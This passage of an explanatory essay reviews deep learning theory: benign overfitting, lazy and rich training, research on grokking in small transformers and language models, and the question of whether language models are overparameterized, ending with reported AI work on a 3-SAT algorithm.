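Suppose there are 1,000 examples, ten directions with variance 1 and 100,000 with variance 0.0001. The three ratios are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. To fit the noise in one example, the solution uses that example's pattern across the weak directions. A new input has almost nothing in common with this pattern, so the prediction for it changes by only about 0.3% of the noise. Over all 1,000 examples, these changes partly cancel, and together they add about 1% of the noise variance to the test error. The weak directions also act like a mild penalty,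 shrinking the ten important weights by about 1%.

The earlier regression with 100 examples and 1,000 equal features fails the test because r₀/n is 10, which means that the signal is spread over too many directions to learn from 100 examples. The noise does little damage, since n/R₀ is 0.1.

The theorem shows that fitting noisy data exactly need not be harmful, but its assumptions are narrow. It requires the average label to be a linear function of the features, and *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that benign overfitting generally disappears when this assumption fails, even if the variances are ideal. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) describes understanding beyond linear regression as "far less developed", even for linear classification.

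### Is every trained network a kernel machine?

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos made a much broader claim in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020). The equation for the rate of change of a prediction holds for any width, so one can add up the changes over the whole of training. Domingos wrote the result as

f(x) = b + Σ aᵢ K_path(x, xᵢ)

where b is the starting model and K_path is the tangent kernel added up along the path that the weights took. This looks like a kernel machine, and no assumption about width went into it.

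The difficulty is that the coefficients aᵢ depend on the new input, whereas in an ordinary kernel machine they are the same for every input. Each aᵢ here is an average over training, weighted by the tangent kernel between xᵢ and the new input. Suppose that a training example pushes predictions with strength 1 in the first half of training and 0.5 in the second. Its coefficient is 0.625 for an input whose similarity to it is 1 in the first half and 3 in the second, but 0.875 if those similarities are reversed. *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) points to this dependence and calls it "a matter of discussion" whether the result goes beyond the class of kernel machines. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) gives an exact version for training in discrete steps, but it needs a separate kernel machine for each step.

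The formula describes training correctly, but it has little predictive value because researchers can't compute K_path without first training the network, and by then the kernel already reflects whatever the network learned. The fixed NTK is useful because researchers can calculate it before training.

### Lazy and rich training

Zhang's doubt about weights that change a great deal proved to be the important one. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research that followed. Researchers now call training *lazy* when the weights barely move and the network acts as a fixed kernel, and *rich* when its hidden units start responding to new features of the data.

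Whether a wide network is lazy depends on how its output is scaled. If the network divides its output by m instead of √m, each weight affects the output by only about 1/m, so the weights have to move substantially to change it. Such a network can learn features even at infinite width. The fixed kernel in Ananthaswamy's article therefore depends on the √m scaling.

The choice of scale matters in small networks too. Simon's team trained a network with 200 hidden units to imitate a network with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with those of the three target units. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the error still fell. Some researchers explain grokking as a late switch from lazy to rich training.

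Lazy networks often need more data than real ones, and a simple case shows why. Suppose 100 independent inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and the target is the product of the first two. The kernel (x·z)² gives equal weight to all 4,950 products of two different inputs. With 500 examples, its predictions are combinations of 500 functions, so on average it can capture at most 500/4,950, or about 10%, of the target's variance. A model that learned which two inputs matter would need only a few examples.

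Belkin's later work gives kernels this ability. He and colleagues, led by Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, proposed a rule for what the first layer of a trained network learns:

W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ average of ∇ₓf ∇ₓfᵀ

The left side shows how heavily the layer weights each input. On the right, ∇ₓf measures how the output responds to small changes in each input. For the product x₁x₂ it is (x₂, x₁, 0, …, 0), so the average is 1 for each of the first two inputs and zero elsewhere. Their kernel machines alternate between fitting the data and reweighting the inputs by this rule. Simon and colleagues call the rule heuristic and inexact, though it often predicts the main directions in the first layer very well and has been only partly explained.

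The complete equivalence Belkin hoped for in 2021 therefore does not hold, but the fixed kernel is still a useful approximation in some cases. Simon's team cites evidence that language models stay close to the lazy regime during fine-tuning, when an existing model is trained further on a narrower task.

### The state of the theory in 2026

In the Simon paper, 14 researchers argue that a theory of deep learning is emerging, which they call "learning mechanics". The group includes Jacot and Eric Michaud, both of whom Ananthaswamy quoted in his Quanta articles. Like physics, the theory would predict averages and other large-scale quantities rather than track every weight. The group's evidence includes solvable cases such as the NTK, the limits of infinite width and depth, and simple laws that researchers first found by experiment.

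Simon's team lists ten open directions. One is to find solvable models of networks that are both deep and nonlinear, since the NTK is linear in its weights and the main alternative is linear in its inputs. Others are to determine whether finite networks are best understood as approximations to infinite ones, and whether deep learning minimizes some measure of complexity, and if so which. Ananthaswamy's remarks about implicit regularization leave this last question open, and Simon's team reports precise answers to it only in "highly specific settings".

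The strongest practical result comes from the study of lazy and rich limits. It is a method for scaling the step size and other settings with width, so that engineers can tune a small network and reuse the settings on a large one. Sceptics reply that toy models or trial and error could have produced the same rules, and that most of the theory explains effects already known from experiments. Simon's team concedes that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". Sceptics also object that a theory of averages would not reveal which algorithm a particular network has learned, so it would fall short of the paper's title. Simon's team largely leaves identifying those algorithms to interpretability research, which studies the insides of trained networks, and hopes to give that research firmer foundations.

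Another criticism is that the missing theory is a theory of data, because no learning method can generalize unless its examples have some structure. Simon's team agrees that such a theory is necessary and lists it among the open directions. But a theory of data could not replace a theory of training. In the example with 100 inputs, a model that first finds the two relevant inputs can learn the product from the same 500 examples that are too few for the fixed kernel.

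## Experiments on training time, and what carries over to large language models

A network can also begin to generalize long after it has fitted its training data, with no change in its size or examples. Ananthaswamy described this effect, called grokking, in Quanta Magazine in April 2024. In his account, a team at OpenAI was training a small transformer to add numbers modulo 97, which is like adding on a clock face with 97 numbers. The network had fitted its training examples but was failing on new ones when a team member went on vacation and forgot to stop the run. It later became accurate on the new ones too.

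*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) covers addition among other operations, but its best-known result is for division modulo 97. They trained a network of about 400,000 parameters on half of the 9,312 possible divisions, or about 86 parameters per training example. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near 1,000,000. The article's simplification matters little, because division modulo 97 is the same task as subtraction modulo 96 with the non-zero numbers relabelled, and the network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol.

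The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. In another of the team's tasks, when the training set held 25–30% of the examples, removing one percentage point raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose together. For one complicated formula, the network never generalized, even when trained on 95% of the examples.

### Clocks and pizzas

Power's team did not work out what rule their network had found. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out the rule found by an even simpler transformer, which they trained on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113. The transformer represented the numbers as points on circles and added them by adding angles.

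An ordinary clock shows how this works. Each hour is 30°, so 10 + 3 becomes 300° + 90° = 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The network works with the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them with two trigonometric identities:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

These are the cosine and sine of 30°. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this result. The answer 1 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 get 0.87, and 7, directly opposite, gets −1.

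With 113 numbers on one circle, the closest wrong answers score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1. Nanda's network widened the gap by using five circles, each with the numbers in a different order. If the five scores count equally, the right answer gets 5 and no wrong answer gets more than 2.6. When the researchers removed the five circles, accuracy fell to chance, and when they removed everything else, performance improved slightly.

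In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this method the clock. They found that similar networks often use another method, the pizza, which takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, that point lies at 15°, half the answer's angle of 30°, so the line from the centre through it identifies the answer. The pizza needs only absolute values, whereas the clock needs multiplication, which a transformer's attention mechanism can supply. Networks with weak attention therefore tended to use the pizza. With a single circle, the pizza can't add opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre, which gives no direction. Using several circles reduces the problem. One network got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three.

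Ananthaswamy reports that about 40% of the solutions were clocks or pizzas and that the MIT team could not decipher the rest. The paper's counts are lower. Among networks with perfect test accuracy, 34% of one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, which both methods require, but only 6–12% of networks with two to four layers did. Other networks arranged them in lines or three-dimensional curves. Even for one simple task, then, an explanation of how one network works doesn't necessarily apply to another.

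### Competition between memorizing and generalizing

Nanda's team also used the five components to track how the rule developed during training. The network memorized its examples in the first 1,400 passes through the data. From then until about pass 9,400, the general rule grew stronger while training and test error stayed flat. Test error fell suddenly only in the last phase, as the network lost what it had memorized. Ananthaswamy therefore describes grokking as a gradual change that looks sudden from outside.

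In the explanation he reports, two circuits (parts of the network that carry out a particular computation) compete. One memorizes the examples and the other applies a general rule. The network learns to memorize first because that is easier, but regularization favours the rule because it incurs a smaller penalty. These experiments usually regularize with weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights.

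Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, derived predictions from this idea. If, for example, the rule needs 300 units of squared weight regardless of the number of examples, and memorizing needs one unit per example, then memorizing needs less weight with 100 examples and the rule needs less with 1,000. A network that has already grokked should therefore go back to memorizing if researchers continue training it on a small enough part of its data. Varma's team observed this and called it ungrokking. They also predicted that a network might generalize late but only partly when the rule and memorizing need similar amounts of weight, and found one that reached 83% test accuracy.

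The experiment with wrong labels also fits this account. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on half of all the sums for one modulus, after replacing 35% of the training answers with random ones. With enough weight decay, test accuracy reached 100% while training accuracy settled near 65%, because the networks gave the true answers even where the training data were wrong. Ananthaswamy reports this result but doesn't mention that it depends on regularization. Without regularization, the networks usually learned the rule but also memorized the wrong answers. Doshi's team could remove the units in these networks that had memorized them, which lowered accuracy on the wrong labels and left test accuracy high.

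### Grokking as a change from lazy to rich training

Ananthaswamy writes that a network ends up with the general solution if training includes regularization. Yet Power's million-step run used no weight decay. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) give another counterexample in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, where a two-layer network grokked modular arithmetic without weight decay. Its weights grew larger as it did so, which a preference for small weights can't explain.

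They propose that the network starts in the lazy regime, where it fits the training data with its initial features, and learns better features only later. This produces grokking when the initial features suit the task badly and there is enough data for a network that learns features to generalize, but not enough for a fixed kernel to do so. The scale of the network's output affects how lazy the training is, so researchers can use it to control grokking. In Kumar's experiments, a larger scale lengthened the delay before the network generalized and a smaller one removed grokking, even in the kind of transformer that Nanda had studied.

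The two explanations are partly compatible. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), training first moves quickly to the lazy solution and then drifts slowly to the rich one. Weight decay causes or speeds up the second stage. Later experiments confirm that the amount of weight decay matters. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), a tenfold increase cut one network's average delay from 220,000 steps to about 25,000, but the benefit did not continue at higher settings.

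Other recent work shows that neither explanation covers every case. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that grokking occurs in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. The model's features are fixed, so it can't switch from lazy to rich training. The paper also notes that experiments support the lazy-to-rich account in neural networks, but that nobody had rigorously proved it from start to finish.

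*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) shows the opposite gap in a model simple enough to solve. In one version, each of the 400 training examples has one weak but perfectly reliable feature and 360 features of pure noise. The weights on the noise features adjust quickly and fit most of the training labels. The weight on the reliable feature is a product of two parameters and grows slowly, so good predictions on new data come later, even without weight decay.

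Too much weight decay prevents them from coming at all. In this model, the contribution of the reliable feature settles near

1 − λ/(εq)

or at zero if that is negative. Here λ is the weight decay, ε is the strength of the feature and q is the share of the labels that the noise can't fit, about 0.1 in this case. With ε = 0.01, a weight decay of 0.0001 gives a contribution of 0.9, and the model groks. A weight decay of 0.001 gives zero, and it never does.

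Gning and Dohmatob warn that similar learning curves can have different causes, which seems the best reading of the evidence. In all these cases a poor solution is quick to learn and a better one is slow, whether because weight decay acts gradually, features change late, or the useful signal is weak. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review, still explains grokking by competing circuits. That account is credible for networks trained with weight decay, where it predicted ungrokking before anyone had reported it, but it is too narrow as a general theory. According to *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), a survey by Bertolotti and Cazzola likewise found that support for the existing explanations varies with the task, the network and the training settings.

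### Larger models

Ananthaswamy ended his article by cautioning that researchers had studied only extremely small networks. He also reported Belkin's doubt that analyzing a solution to modular arithmetic would reveal the general principles behind generalization. Belkin said researchers also have to study the broader picture.

Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images, language and molecules, but they induced it deliberately by changing the size of the initial weights, and could eliminate it in arithmetic the same way. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and Gaussian processes. Bigger networks are not always more likely to grok. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), the range of sizes that reliably grokked narrowed as the modulus increased, and for the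 moduli 193, 197 and 199, no size tested showed a delay in all ten runs.

The evidence from language models concerns pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one). In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined ten saved versions of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters that was trained on most of its text about once. They matched groups of training passages with similar test questions and found that accuracy on the questions often rose well after the error on the passages had levelled off. The delay was longer for harder material. They found no moment at which the whole model grokked.

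It is doubtful that this is the same effect. Li's team counted a passage as memorized when its error became low and stable, but acknowledge that this can happen before the model has seen the passage, in which case the low error is a kind of generalization. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, add that Li's team fine-tuned each version before testing it, so the delays may not come from pretraining alone.

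Muckatira's team trained its own models, with 35 to 130 million parameters, on about 200 million tokens and tested whether they preferred a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. For five grammatical patterns, the models reached 80% accuracy sooner when the key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text than when it had not. Random divisions of the test sentences rarely produced such a gap. This is better evidence of a delay, but phrases that appear in the training text probably also contain more common words, which could make them easier. Unlike Power's network, the models had not fitted their training data perfectly before they generalized.

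### Are language models overparameterized?

Power's network had far more parameters than training examples, whereas language models usually have fewer parameters than training tokens. Meta reports that the largest version of Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 39 per parameter. Li's team cites a much smaller model with 162 million parameters, trained on 40 billion tokens, or about 250 per parameter. Comparable figures for the leading commercial models are generally not public.

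Comparing storage is a firmer test than counting tokens against parameters, which is only a rough one. If each token contained just one bit of information that Llama could not work out from general patterns, memorizing the whole text would take 39 bits per parameter, but a parameter typically takes up 16. Llama could not memorize the whole text, so it is not overparameterized for its pretraining data as a whole. It can still memorize passages, especially ones that appear many times. Fine-tuning is different because, with 10,000 examples, the same model has about 40 million parameters per example.

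This changes the puzzle that Ananthaswamy describes. When a model sees each passage only once, its error on a passage is measured before it learns from that passage, so training error is close to test error. The model never fits its training data perfectly, so we have little need to explain why a perfect fit did no harm. We need to explain instead why training a model to predict text makes it good at so many other tasks.

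### New examples and new kinds of problem

Grokking experiments test a network on entries left out of the table it was trained on. Nanda's network can complete sums modulo 113 that it was not trained on, but it cannot represent a sum modulo 114. Learning theory normally uses "generalization" to mean success on new examples of a familiar kind, which is a different ability from solving a new kind of problem.

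Ananthaswamy doubted that language models had this second ability. On Mindscape in November 2025, he said it would be "impossible at this point" for a model trained only on physics from before general relativity to come up with Einstein's theory. He argued that making language models larger would not be enough, because they need enormous amounts of data and because they sample each word from a probability distribution, so nothing guarantees a correct answer. He thought it very unlikely that such systems could do what Kepler did, though he would not rule it out. He guessed that AI was "two or three breakthroughs away from something quite transformative".

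Less than a year later, an AI system solved a problem whose answer was not in its training data. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that an internal Claude model had found the core of a new algorithm with no human input. The 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true or false for n variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption in computer science, was that any method must take exponential time in the worst case. The algorithm refutes it because its exponent grows more slowly than n. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that OpenAI's AI refuted the same hypothesis that month with a machine-checked proof, and that researchers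 posted simpler proofs within days.

This result is strong evidence against Ananthaswamy's doubt about new problems. It also weakens his argument about correctness, because a model that is often wrong can still make discoveries if someone can check its proofs. It doesn't affect his point about data, since it doesn't show how much text the model needed. It also doesn't settle the question about Kepler and Einstein, who had to find new concepts, whereas 3-SAT came with a precise statement of what would count as a solution. Nor does it show whether the model depended on the kind of breakthroughs he expected.

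The 3-SAT result shows that the model could find the algorithm, and the proof explains why the algorithm works, but neither explains how training produced that ability. For addition modulo 113, by contrast, Nanda's team could identify the five components that produced the answers and follow their growth during training.
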